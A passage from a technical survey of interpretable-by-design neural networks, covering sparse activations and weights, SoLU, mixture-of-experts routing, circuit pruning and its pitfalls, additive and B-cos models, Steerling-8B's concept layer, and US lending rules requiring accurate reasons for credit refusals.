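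EVAL-X, in the form Jethani and colleagues used, measures whether the selected values predict the true label, which they may do even if the network relied on something else. Puli and colleagues note that to explain a model instead of the data, one should replace the true labels with the model's outputs. A more direct check is to change the unselected inputs and rerun both the selector and the predictor. Suppose a lender's network selects the applicant's account number for every refusal and the application date for every approval. If an auditor changes the applicant's debt and reruns only the predictor, the decision doesn't change, but rerunning the selector too may turn a refusal into an approval, which would show that the debt mattered.

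## Sparse activations and sparse weights

Gates and selectors set some of a network's inputs to zero, and sparse attention does the same to some of the attention weights between positions. Designers can also make a network's own units and connections sparse, in three senses. A network has sparse activations if only a few of its units are active for any one input, and the active units show which parts of the network produced the output. It has sparse experts if it contains many sub-networks but uses only a few for each input, and the choice of sub-networks may show what kind of input it is handling. It has sparse weights if most of its connections are zero for every input, and the remaining connections show which parts can affect which others.

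All of these are facts about internal parts, and relating them to the inputs takes a further step. In the small credit network, take the applicant with an income of 15, a debt of 10 and two missed payments. Unit A is zero and unit B is 5, so only unit B is active and the score is 30. Income still matters to this score, even though unit B has no connection from it, because an income of 40 would have made unit A active and raised the score to 50. In a language model the active units may be dozens of layers above the words, so tracing them back takes many more steps.

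### Why one unit responds to unrelated things

A list of active units explains little if nobody knows what each unit stands for. The designers of a concept layer name its units in advance, but in an ordinary layer a single unit often responds to things with no obvious connection. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a unit that responds to paws, cats' heads and the fronts of cars.

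Their preferred explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can perform better by representing more concepts than it has units, so that concepts share units. Suppose a layer with two units represents tennis as (1, 0), tax as (0, 1) and whales as (0.7, 0.7). A later unit can detect whales by adding the two activations and subtracting 1.2, which gives 0.2 for whales and a negative number for tennis or tax alone. It makes a mistake only when a text is about both tennis and tax, because (1, 1) also gives a positive number. If such texts are rare, representing a third concept is worth the occasional mistake. But someone who sees only that the tennis unit is active can't tell whether the text is about tennis or whales.

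### SoLU and the return of hidden information

Elhage and colleagues, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, tried to discourage this sharing by changing one function. The feed-forward layers of a transformer usually apply a function to each unit separately. SoLU, short for softmax linear unit, makes the units in a layer compete:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

With four units, it has these effects:

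- (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0)
- (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes about (1.9, 0, 1.9, 0)
- (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25)

A concept with its own unit keeps almost its full size, while one spread over four units shrinks to a quarter of its size. The small activations are close to zero but never exactly zero.

With SoLU alone, models performed like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller, as expected if superposition had been useful to them. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding LayerNorm, a standard step that rescales a layer's activations to a fixed overall size. Models from 10 million to 50 billion parameters then performed like ordinary models within 5% of their size.

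To test whether the units had become easier to understand, some of the researchers looked at text snippets that strongly activated a unit, without knowing which model it came from. They spent one or two minutes on each unit and counted it as interpretable if a single rule covered at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable units rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest, 64-layer model, it rose only from 33% to 42%. They judged 60 units from each model, so the increase in the largest model is about five units and could easily be due to chance.

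Some of the units were quite specific. One responded to numbers only when they counted people, and three others responded to "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans respectively. In a one-layer model, the researchers could also check a unit's effect on the output directly. A unit active on base64, a way of writing data as strings of mixed letters, made more such strings more likely and common English words less likely.

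LayerNorm complicates these results because it can undo SoLU's overall shrinking of spread-out patterns. It gives the same output for (0.4, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3) as for (4, 1, 2, 3), so a pattern that SoLU has shrunk tenfold can return to full size before it reaches the next layer. SoLU still exaggerates the differences between units. The researchers judged the units before this rescaling, when the spread-out patterns were faint and easy to miss.

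They then examined a unit that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially for parts of the body. One of them sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this description. Many more of the weak activations came from unrelated text after LayerNorm than before it. The sorting was informal and not blinded, but the result fits the idea that LayerNorm lets hidden concepts back in. Elhage and colleagues warn that looking only at the SoLU activations could give someone "a false sense" of understanding all the concepts in a layer. In a later note, they became more doubtful about their measure, because a unit can have one clear meaning when it is strongly active and several others when it isn't.

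### Experts chosen for each input

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces one large feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The main purpose is to save computation, but the router's choice would also be informative if each expert handled a different subject, such as medicine or mathematics.

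In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) tested this on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a long list of numbers, mostly zeros, each ideally standing for one concept. For each expert, they took the 20 concepts that best predicted whether the router would choose it and counted how many of about 50 clusters of meaning those concepts fell into. The average was 11.3 clusters per expert, compared with 1 for a perfectly coherent expert and about 16.6 for concepts assigned at random. One cluster is a demanding standard, since a broad subject such as medicine might cover several, but the average is still closer to the random figure than to 1.

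An expert's number is therefore a poor label for what an input is about. Lasy and colleagues instead described each expert as a collection of unrelated concepts. A language model using these descriptions to predict which tokens each expert would receive scored 0.49, compared with 0.30 when it used descriptions based on the tokens each expert usually receives. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026), by contrast, argues that experts are focused enough for useful labels, though it doesn't claim that each one handles a single concept.

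Other researchers have designed the experts or the router to be easier to interpret. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) introduced MoE-X, whose router sends each token to the experts it predicts will have the fewest active units. Like the hidden units of the credit network, the experts use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This reduced the average number of active units from about 4,091 to 166.

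In one study, eight-layer models were trained on written records of chess games, where the board position gives known facts to compare with the units. "Coverage" is the F1 score of the single unit that best detects each fact about the board, averaged over all the facts. "Reconstruction" measures how well the whole position can be recovered from the activations.

| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
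|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dense model | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense model with SoLU | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Ordinary experts and router | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| ReLU experts, ordinary router | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| MoE-X (ReLU experts, new router) | 0.428 | 0.840 |

MoE-X predicted the next character of the game record about as well as the dense model. But nearly all of its improvement in reconstruction over ordinary experts came from ReLU, and the new router added only 0.011. SoLU did worse than the ordinary dense model on both measures, which is another reason for caution about how Anthropic's researchers judged its units. The chess scores also don't show which inputs mattered. A knight's presence on a certain square depends on many earlier moves, so a unit that detects the knight doesn't show which of those moves affected the prediction.

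Some routers choose the expert whose stored vector is closest in direction to the token's vector, so that people can inspect these stored vectors. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) found that this made routing easier to inspect but didn't make the experts more specialised. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) uses a similar router with very small experts and classifies 15% of them as single-topic specialists.

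*Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) shrinks each expert to a single unit and removes the nonlinear function. In the largest models, fewer than 0.1% of the feed-forward parameters are active for any token. Once the router has set its weights, the layer's output is a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, so each number's contribution can be calculated exactly. The calculation holds those weights fixed, as RETAIN's formula for patient records does with its own weights. Unlike RETAIN's inputs, however, the numbers this layer receives already mix information from several words. In a small model trained on children's stories, Schug found that the router chose similar sets of units for different characters' names, and that pronouns formed groups nearby.

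### Training with almost every weight at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) have done the most detailed work on sparse weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers similar to GPT-2 to predict Python code. In the sparsest ones, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each unit then has few connections, which makes it harder for the network to spread a concept over many units.

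After each training step, the algorithm keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. If it keeps two weights out of 0.9, −0.4, 0.3 and 0.05, the result is 0.9, −0.4, 0 and 0. Training starts with every weight in use, and the number kept falls gradually, usually over the first half of training. A weight at zero still receives a gradient, so it can return if a later update makes it large enough. The team also tried hard concrete gates, which some designers use to select inputs, but these gave slightly worse predictions at every level of sparsity.

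They used pruning to find the circuit for each of 20 simple tasks they wrote. In each task, the model has to choose between two possible next tokens, such as a single or double quote mark at the end of a string. For each task, they gave every node a gate that is either open or closed. A node is a very small part of the network, such as one feed-forward unit or one number in an attention head's key. A closed gate freezes the node at its average value over ordinary code, rather than at zero, so the node no longer responds to the input. They then trained the gates, but not the model's weights, to keep the task loss low with as few gates open as possible. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer.

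### From a quote mark to the output

In Python, a string that opens with a double quote mark has to close with one, and the same goes for single quote marks. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges, where an edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. It works as follows:

1. The opening token is a bracket followed by a quote mark. From this token's starting vector, the first feed-forward layer computes two signals. A "quote detector" is positive for either kind of quote mark, and a "type" signal is positive for a double one and negative for a single one.
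2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the quote detector as its key. The query at the last position is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening quote mark.
3. The head uses the type signal as its value, and so copies the type to the last position.
4. A positive number there makes a double quote mark more likely, and a negative number makes a single one more likely.

This trace leads back to an input, since both signals come from the opening token's starting vector. Within this circuit, the attended position therefore represents its token, which the attention weights alone couldn't have shown. The explanation covers only the choice between the two kinds of quote mark, not why the string ends where it does.

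Gao and colleagues ran a better test on a circuit for closing lists, a task in which the model must write one closing bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. They found that one attention head averages a signal for opening brackets evenly over the text, and a second head responds if the average is high enough for a nested list. Because the signal is an average rather than a count, it weakens as the text gets longer. Two opening brackets among 40 tokens average 0.05, less than the 0.1 for one bracket among ten. The team therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. They could also make it write two brackets after a simple list by putting an unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment. The failure on long lists occurred in the complete model, and even in dense models of similar ability, which is good evidence that the circuit reflects a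 real mechanism.

### Smaller circuits at a high price

At the same task loss, circuits in a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model that predicted code about equally well. Part of this gap arises because size is measured in edges, and a dense model has hardly any zero weights, so the same number of nodes would have many more edges. Small circuits can still be hard to trace. The main parts of the quote circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses nine. The six main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and other parts that the team left out of its description have 1,217 more. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could have traced the bracket circuit without already knowing the task.

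Making a model sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but the team has not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because AI chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers and scattered zeros reduce the work only slightly. The team thinks models of this kind are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

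Instead, they suggest using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained pairs of models together, with "bridges" that translate the activations of one into those of the other. When they changed the type signal in a sparse model and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote mark. A similar change for a different task had a weaker effect. These experiments, on four-layer models, show that the two models share some signals, but not that they share whole circuits.

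OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes the quote circuit as sufficient and necessary for the task, meaning that the circuit works without the rest of the model and the model fails without it. The research paper is more cautious and explains that freezing nodes at their averages is a weaker test than causal scrubbing, which requires that the result stay the same when an irrelevant node takes any value it has on ordinary text. The circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing.

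### A circuit for a nonsense task

In February 2026 a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program published a replication that raised stronger doubts about pruning. The researcher trained sparse and dense models on simple stories and pruned them for three tasks, such as choosing "he" or "she" to match a name. The main result mostly held up, with smaller circuits in the sparse models on two tasks and in some of them on the third. The researcher measured circuit size in nodes, so the advantage doesn't come only from counting edges.

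The researcher then pruned a model for a nonsense task. After a clause about a man, such as "when Leo went home", the right answer was "is", and after a clause about a woman it was "when". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The ordinary pronoun task needed only about ten nodes, so the nonsense task was harder, but the model should have had no circuit for it. Apparently, when there are thousands of nodes to keep or freeze, training the gates can build a new mechanism from the model's parts instead of finding one the model uses.

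Circuits for sensible tasks had problems too. One attention head attended strongly to the name in the complete model but equally to every token in the pruned pronoun circuit, where it worked only because the remaining value nodes responded almost exclusively to names. One node was positive for male names in the complete model but negative for female names after pruning, and another detected questions only after pruning.

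Another test checked whether a circuit would generalise as the model did. The prompts mentioned two people, and the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first. During pruning the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person. The full model gave the right answer an average probability of 0.81 when both people had the same gender, so it can't have relied on that shortcut. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits gave the right answer a probability near zero on same-gender prompts.

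Normalisation again played a part, because a pruned circuit has smaller activations and the final normalisation step scales them up. A few nodes can then affect the output much more than they did in the complete model. When the researcher fixed the scaling at its original level, the circuits had to be much larger. They generalised better in one model but worse in another, so the scaling wasn't the whole problem.

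OpenAI's team had frozen pruned nodes at their averages, but the replication set them to zero because this gave smaller circuits. The researcher later thought that using averages might have produced more faithful circuits. The researcher also points out that the results reveal little about sparse training itself, because the fault lies in the pruning. But they do mean that a small circuit with high accuracy isn't enough to show how a model works. OpenAI's bracket circuit has better support, because it predicted mistakes that the full model then made.

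### Describing one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided pruning by changing one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero, ran the model on ordinary text and recorded where its predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short rules in Python to describe those places. For one weight in OpenAI's sparse model, the rule was that the current word is "import" or "from".

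To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it didn't. A rule passes if the first restoration recovers at least 75% of the weight's effect on the loss and the second recovers at most 25%. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it where the rule applies leaves the loss 0.0002 above normal, that recovers 80% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else leaves the loss 0.0009 above normal, that recovers 10%, so the rule passes. They rejected any rule that applied to more than half of all positions as too vague.

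They tested the rules on the text used to write them, on new text, and on ten further samples, where a weight's average score had to pass reliably. The figures are percentages of the nonzero weights they sampled:

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten further samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse story model | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense story model | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
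| Pythia-70m, a dense model | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The two story models come from the February replication and have the same architecture and training text, so they give the fairest comparison. On the strictest test, the share of weights with a reliable description was about six times as high in the sparse model as in the other. This result supports sparse training without relying on the pruning method that the replication criticised. However, most nonzero weights in both sparse models failed that test. The shares also depended heavily on which language model wrote the rules, although the ranking of the four models did not change.

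Such a rule identifies where in a text a weight matters, which is closer to the inputs than a list of active units. But as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge, it doesn't show what the weight computes there. Most of the rules also use only a single token or its immediate neighbours, so they can't describe a weight that depends on, for example, whether a passage is about a person.

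## Networks whose output is an exact sum of contributions

An attention weight is only one factor in what a word adds to the score, so the word with the largest weight can contribute the least. Some designs avoid this problem by computing the output as a sum and using its terms as the explanation. The terms always add up to the output exactly, but this alone doesn't make them a good explanation of which inputs mattered.

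### One small network for each input

A neural additive model gives every input feature its own small network, which receives only that feature and returns one number. The model adds these numbers to a constant:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Suppose a lender uses such a model to predict repayment, and the constant is −0.5. For one applicant, income adds 0.9, missed payments subtract 1.2, and time in the current job adds 0.3. The score is −0.5 + 0.9 − 1.2 + 0.3 = −0.5. The function 1 / (1 + exp(−score)) turns this into a repayment probability of about 0.38.

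The terms add up to a score rather than a probability, so the same term can change the probability by different amounts. Without the −1.2 for missed payments, this applicant's probability would be 0.67, which is 29 percentage points higher. For someone whose other terms add up to 3, the same −1.2 lowers the probability only from 0.95 to 0.86.

A network's output is easy to write as an exact sum, but the terms can misstate the effect of changing an input. When both hidden units of the small credit network are active, its score equals 90 + income − 4 × debt − 20 × missed payments. For the applicant who scored 50, the terms are 90 + 40 − 40 − 40, which add up to exactly 50, but removing the missed payments would add only 10 points, not the 40 that the last term suggests. In a neural additive model, a separate small network computes each term from one input, so a change in missed payments changes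 only its own term. A plot of each small network's output against its input therefore shows the whole model.

The size of each term still depends on the choice of reference point. If the lender adds 1 to every value of the income curve and subtracts 1 from every value of the missed-payments curve, this applicant's contributions become +1.9 and −2.2, but no prediction changes. Designers usually subtract each curve's average over the training data, so that the curve averages zero, and add that average to the constant. An income term of +0.9 then means that this applicant's income contributes 0.9 more than income does on average.

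Because each term depends on a single input, no input can change the effect of another. In the credit network, how much debt hurts an applicant depends on income, and a sum of single-input terms can't reproduce that. Designers can add terms for pairs of inputs, each of which can be plotted as a two-dimensional map. But 30 features form 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, and a sum of several thousand terms is no easier to read than an ordinary network, even though it is exact. Designers therefore usually stop at pairs and keep only a few. A sparsity penalty like the one on input gates can do this by switching off whole terms, leaving a shorter sum for each applicant.

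### When two inputs carry the same information

Suppose that in the lender's data, people with high incomes nearly always have long tenure. Both are measured in standard deviations above the average, and the applicant scores 1 on each. The table shows three models whose income and tenure curves are straight lines. The last column gives the prediction for a second person who matches the applicant on income and missed payments but has only average tenure.

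| Model | Income term | Tenure term | Applicant's probability | Second person's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.9 | +0.3 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| B | +0.3 | +0.9 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| C | +1.5 | −0.3 | 0.38 | 0.45 |

All three models give the applicant the same probability, and each decomposition is exact for its own model. Their predictions differ for the second person, but the training data contain few people like that. If the correlation between income and tenure is 0.99, the scores of models A and B typically differ by about 0.085, or two percentage points at this applicant's probability. The lender could hardly tell the two models apart using its data, so chance in training could decide which one it gets.

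If the lender uses model A, tenure did help this applicant, but that doesn't show that tenure makes people more likely to repay, or that it would help under another equally accurate model. Under model C, long tenure counts against the applicant, which matters if the lender has to rank its reasons for a refusal. A sparsity penalty might drop tenure and give income the full +1.2, but, as with gates, it could almost as easily drop income instead.

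Madsen and colleagues discuss the same problem in language models, citing evidence that equally accurate networks can give the same input contributions of opposite sign. They propose fixing the list of possible terms, and the meaning of a missing input, before training. This makes explanations from different training runs easier to compare, but runs can still divide credit differently between terms that carry the same information.

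### One linear map for each image

A single pixel means little without its neighbours, so an image classifier with a separate network for each pixel would perform poorly. The networks in Böhle, Fritz and Schiele's *B-cos Networks* let pixels interact, but each output is still a sum of contributions from individual pixels.

An ordinary unit computes a weighted sum, which equals the length of its input times the length of its weights times the cosine of the angle between them. A B-cos unit fixes the length of the weights at 1 and raises the cosine to a power B:

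output = ‖x‖ × |cos(x, w)|ᴮ × sign of the cosine

Take inputs of 3 and 4, which have length 5, and weights of 1 and 0. The cosine is 0.6, so with B = 2 the output is 5 × 0.36 = 1.8. The ordinary weighted sum would be 3, and the unit has in effect multiplied it by 0.6. For this input, it acts like a linear unit with weights of 0.6 and 0. Every layer likewise acts as a table of weights that depends on the image, and multiplying the tables together gives one table for the whole network:

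output = W(x) x

A pixel's contribution to a class is its value times its weight in that class's row of W(x). The contributions add up to the class's output without a constant like the 90 in the credit network.

Networks with ReLU units, such as the credit network, also reduce to a linear map for each input, but Böhle and colleagues point out that these maps are usually hard for people to interpret and do poorly in tests. The cosine in a B-cos unit is meant to change this. The unit reaches its largest possible output only when its weights point in the same direction as its input, and the training loss rewards large outputs for the correct class. The weights therefore come to resemble patterns typical of the class, and the row for a class, displayed as colours, often looks like the object. A higher B strengthens this effect.

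The team converted four standard image classifiers by replacing every weighted sum and removing the other nonlinear steps, except that each unit passes on the larger of two B-cos outputs. These are the percentages of ImageNet photographs they classified correctly:

| Architecture | Ordinary | B-cos |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 69.0 | 69.6 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.3 | 71.7 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4 | 73.3 |
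| InceptionNet | 77.3 | 75.4 |

Training the B-cos DenseNet for twice as long, with a different learning schedule, raised its accuracy to 74.4%. Converting to B-cos made training and prediction up to 60% slower. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, raising B from 1.25 to 2.5 lowered accuracy from 93.8% to 92.4% but made the maps clearly better at locating objects.

To measure this, Böhle and colleagues arranged nine photographs of different classes in a three-by-three grid and computed a map for each class. The score is the share of positive contributions that fall on the correct photograph, so a map that spread those contributions evenly would score 1/9. On 500 grids, the B-cos maps scored close to the maximum of 1. They beat Grad-CAM, LIME, RISE and four gradient-based methods applied to the same networks. None of these methods did better on the ordinary versions of the networks.

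Unlike scoring against hand-drawn outlines, this test doesn't mark a map down for highlighting the grass around a cow, because the grass is in the same photograph. But it doesn't check which pixels within the photograph mattered. The team also used only images that the networks classified correctly and with the most confidence.

When pixels change, W(x) changes too, which may help explain B-cos's mixed results in the deletion and insertion tests on bird photographs. In the example with inputs of 3 and 4, the second input has a weight of zero, so its contribution is zero. But if the second input is changed to zero, the remaining input lines up perfectly with the weights, and the output rises from 1.8 to 3. When inputs interact, an exact sum correctly divides up the current output but doesn't predict what the output would be without one of them. RETAIN's contributions for patient records have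 the same limitation.

The sum is still useful for comparing classes within one image. When a network scored a photograph 50.3% for "container ship" and 49.7% for "rapeseed", subtracting one class's map from the other's showed which regions favoured each class.

### Steerling-8B's concept layer

Words interact as much as pixels do, since the effect of "not" depends on what follows it. Steerling-8B, the language model from Guide Labs, therefore keeps a transformer underneath and puts the sum at the end. The transformer produces a vector h at each position, and a concept layer splits it into three parts:

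h = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

The known part combines vectors for 33,732 labelled concepts, such as academic publishing, and the unknown part combines vectors for 101,196 concepts that the model learned without labels. The model's last step is linear, so each candidate token's raw score, or logit, splits into the same parts and then into a term for each concept. To keep the sum readable, the finished model uses at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts for each logit.

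The sum is exact because the residual is defined as the logit minus the concepts' contributions. If the logit is 10 and the concepts contribute 3, the residual is 7. If the concepts were meaningless and contributed −4, the residual would be 14 and the sum would still be exact.

The size of the residual is therefore more informative than the exactness. Madsen and colleagues add up the sizes of the three parts of a logit, ignoring their signs, and report the share that belongs to concepts. It was 87.6% before the model learned to follow instructions and 89.3% afterwards, which leaves the residual 12.4% and 10.7%. The share has two weaknesses:

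- It ignores cancellation. If the known concepts contribute +3, the unknown ones −2 and the residual +1, the concepts' share is 83%, although the residual equals half of the logit.
- It counts the unknown concepts as explained, although they had no labels in training.

Removing the residual would automatically raise the share to 100%. But in a smaller model, removing it lowered accuracy from about 36% to 31% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, so Guide Labs kept the residual.

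The five conditions that Madsen and colleagues set for an inherently interpretable model have names, and only some of them hold by construction:

| Condition | Requirement | Status for Steerling-8B's concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The attributed parts belong to the computation | Holds by construction |
| Agreement | The attribution predicts the effect of an intervention | Holds by algebra for a change in the concept layer |
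| Validity | Training included that kind of intervention | Depends on the training method |
| Interpretation | The labels describe what the parts encode | Measured at 3.77 to 3.81 out of 5 |
| Coverage | The parts account for a stated share of the output | Measured at 87.6% to 89.3% |

The algebra behind agreement covers one logit at one step and keeps the residual at its old value. If the model recomputed the residual after the change, the new residual would cancel the change.

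Another language model produced the interpretation score by comparing each label with the tokens that the concept's vector promotes most. Guide Labs also ran a study with people, but it tested the labels against text rather than the model's vectors. Nine people saw lists of words typical of texts with a given concept. In 55% of responses they found a recognisable idea in the list, and in 17% they judged the list incoherent. In a blind comparison on 34 concepts, Guide Labs' labels scored 3.98 out of 5 for fit, compared with 3.50 for labels written by other participants.

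Correlated inputs are a problem here too, because if the known and unknown concepts encode the same information, the division of a logit between them is partly arbitrary. Madsen and colleagues penalised this overlap during training, but their measure of it, for which lower is better, rose from 1.55 to 2.86 when the model was trained to follow instructions. The split is therefore less trustworthy in the instruction-following version, even though concepts account for slightly more of its output.

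### Training with missing words

The concept terms don't show which words of a prompt mattered, because the transformer has mixed the words together before the concept layer. To find which words mattered, Guide Labs relies on how it trained the model. Steerling-8B learned by recovering words that had been randomly replaced with a mask marker, so texts with missing words resemble its training data. During instruction training, Guide Labs masked words in users' questions as well as in the answers, so that questions with parts removed would still resemble that data.

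Too much masking lowered accuracy. In the main training run, the average share of masked words rose from 20% to 80%. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, peaked around the midpoint and then fell by about a quarter. In a short follow-up run with masking rates spread evenly, accuracy recovered from 29.8% to 41.6%, while a run that kept masking at about 80% ended at 28.0%.

The paper defines a word's attribution as the effect of masking it, but the scores it displays come from integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from the mask to the word. If one word moves along its path while the others stay fixed, the result approximates the effect of masking that word. If all the words move together, as they usually do in this method, each word's score depends on how the model handles blends of mask and word, which don't occur in training. The paper's formula gives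 the path for one word but doesn't specify whether the others stay fixed.

The paper illustrates input attribution with a highlighted example, but none of its four interpretability metrics tests it. A direct test would mask the highest-scoring words and check whether the logit changes as predicted, with randomly chosen words masked for comparison. Steerling-8B is unusually well suited to this test because it was trained on masked text.

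Training a model on masked inputs doesn't solve every problem with removing words, since other words can still supply the same information. The mask also represents an unknown word rather than the absence of one. In "Paris is the capital of France", the model could probably guess a masked "France", so the word would get a low score even if the model normally relies on it.

### Cost and scale

To measure how much the concept layer reduces performance, Madsen and colleagues trained language models of various sizes with and without it, including both the usual kind, which predicts the next token, and the kind that fills in gaps. They conclude that the layer shifts the curve of performance against computation by a small, fixed amount, with no growing penalty. One reason to expect this is that the same concept library makes up about 89% of a model with a 10-million-parameter transformer but only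 4% of Steerling-8B.

The paper lists between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3.09 × 10²⁰ training operations for these runs, a factor of about 50, which is a narrower range than its phrase "three orders of magnitude" suggests. Steerling-8B took about 250 times as much computation as the largest of these runs. A formula fitted to the smaller models predicted Steerling-8B's loss fairly well, giving 2.61 when the actual loss was 2.72. But the concept layer's effect on performance at full scale is an extrapolation, because there is no model of the same size without the layer to compare against.

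The interpretability measures generally improved with more computation, and trends from the small models closely predicted most of Steerling-8B's values. Concepts contributed 87.6% of its output, compared with a predicted 91.5%. Predictions for the overlap between known and unknown concepts disagreed. The actual value of 1.55 was better than the 2.16 predicted by a formula based on total computation, but worse than the 0.62 predicted by a second formula, which treated model size and training data separately and fitted the small models better.

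Madsen and colleagues also compared Steerling-8B with open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The figures are average scores in percent, on seven tests for the base models and six for the versions trained to follow instructions:

| Model | Base version | Instruction version |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
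| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not compared |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base version is about 11% below the average of the others, close to the paper's claim of "within ~10%", and the instruction version is about 26% below. LLaDA, the most similar in design because it also learns by filling in masked words, did much better in both comparisons. The models also differ in training data and computation, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the gap comes from the concept layer.

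### An outside test

The Guide Labs team wrote the paper and also offers Steerling-8B to users through a product called Clarity, so independent tests are especially valuable. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran one in March, before Guide Labs' August paper. They gave the model 400 patient descriptions or messages from patients, 144 of which involved a hazard that needed action. Steerling-8B recognised the hazard in 51 of those 144.

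They then tried to correct the model's mistakes through the concept layer. For each case, they chose the 20 concepts most associated with that kind of hazard and set their activations to various levels. The main results come from 132 hazards in cases written by a physician. The model had missed 85 of these and caught 47. Of the fixed levels, zero worked best, but it corrected only 17 of the misses and spoiled 25 of the correct answers. Setting randomly chosen concepts to zero corrected 26 and spoiled 29, and the difference was not statistically significant.

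Switching hazard concepts *off* helped the model recognise hazards, although it should have made detection worse if the concepts worked as their labels suggest. Basu and colleagues generated the model's baseline answers by random sampling, so almost any disturbance might have changed some of them, which could explain why random concepts did about as well. Only 8% of the concepts in the library, which they describe as medical, fall under medicine, so it may lack suitable ones for some hazards.

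The test concerned steering, not input attribution, and it doesn't contradict the algebra. The effect of changing a concept on one logit is exactly predictable, but an answer about a patient is up to 300 tokens long, and each token affects the ones the model fills in later. Only an experiment can show whether the whole answer changes as intended, and in this experiment it didn't.

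## What financial regulators require

Financial rules rarely mention attention weights, gates or any other part of a network. They regulate what a lender must be able to explain, and to whom. Four duties are easy to confuse:

1. Give a refused applicant the reasons.
2. Give people who ask an account of how an automated decision works.
3. Document and validate the model.
4. Use a model that is interpretable by design.

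A lender can meet the first three with a post-hoc explanation, provided the explanation is accurate. Only the fourth would rule out whole classes of model, and none of the main rules in the United States, the European Union or Canada imposes it on lenders, though some of those rules make complex models harder to use.

### Reasons for a refusal in the United States

The clearest duty to give reasons comes from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal law against discrimination in lending. It applies to creditors whatever technology they use. The rule's text, the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, gives a creditor 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. A refusal must come with reasons, or with notice that the applicant can ask for them within 60 days. Businesses with revenue above $1 million get written reasons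 only if they request them in writing. The reasons must be specific and the principal ones for the refusal, so a creditor can't just say that the applicant's score was too low.

The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". In effect, the explanation must be faithful, not merely plausible. If a car's age was a principal reason, the notice must list "age of automobile", even if the applicant can't see how that relates to repaying a loan. But the notice needn't be detailed. It can list "length of residence" without indicating that the residence was too short, and the commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

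A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders that use a credit score to disclose the key factors that lowered it. Disclosing those factors doesn't satisfy Regulation B, because they explain the score rather than the lender's decision.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, once went further. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) took the position that creditors may not use a complex algorithm if doing so leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. A footnote added that creditors must be able to validate post-hoc explanations, because these approximate the model, and that this "may not be possible with less interpretable models". A second circular, 2023-03, published in the Federal Register (2024), warned against vague reasons. If an algorithm refuses someone because of their profession, "insufficient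 projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason.

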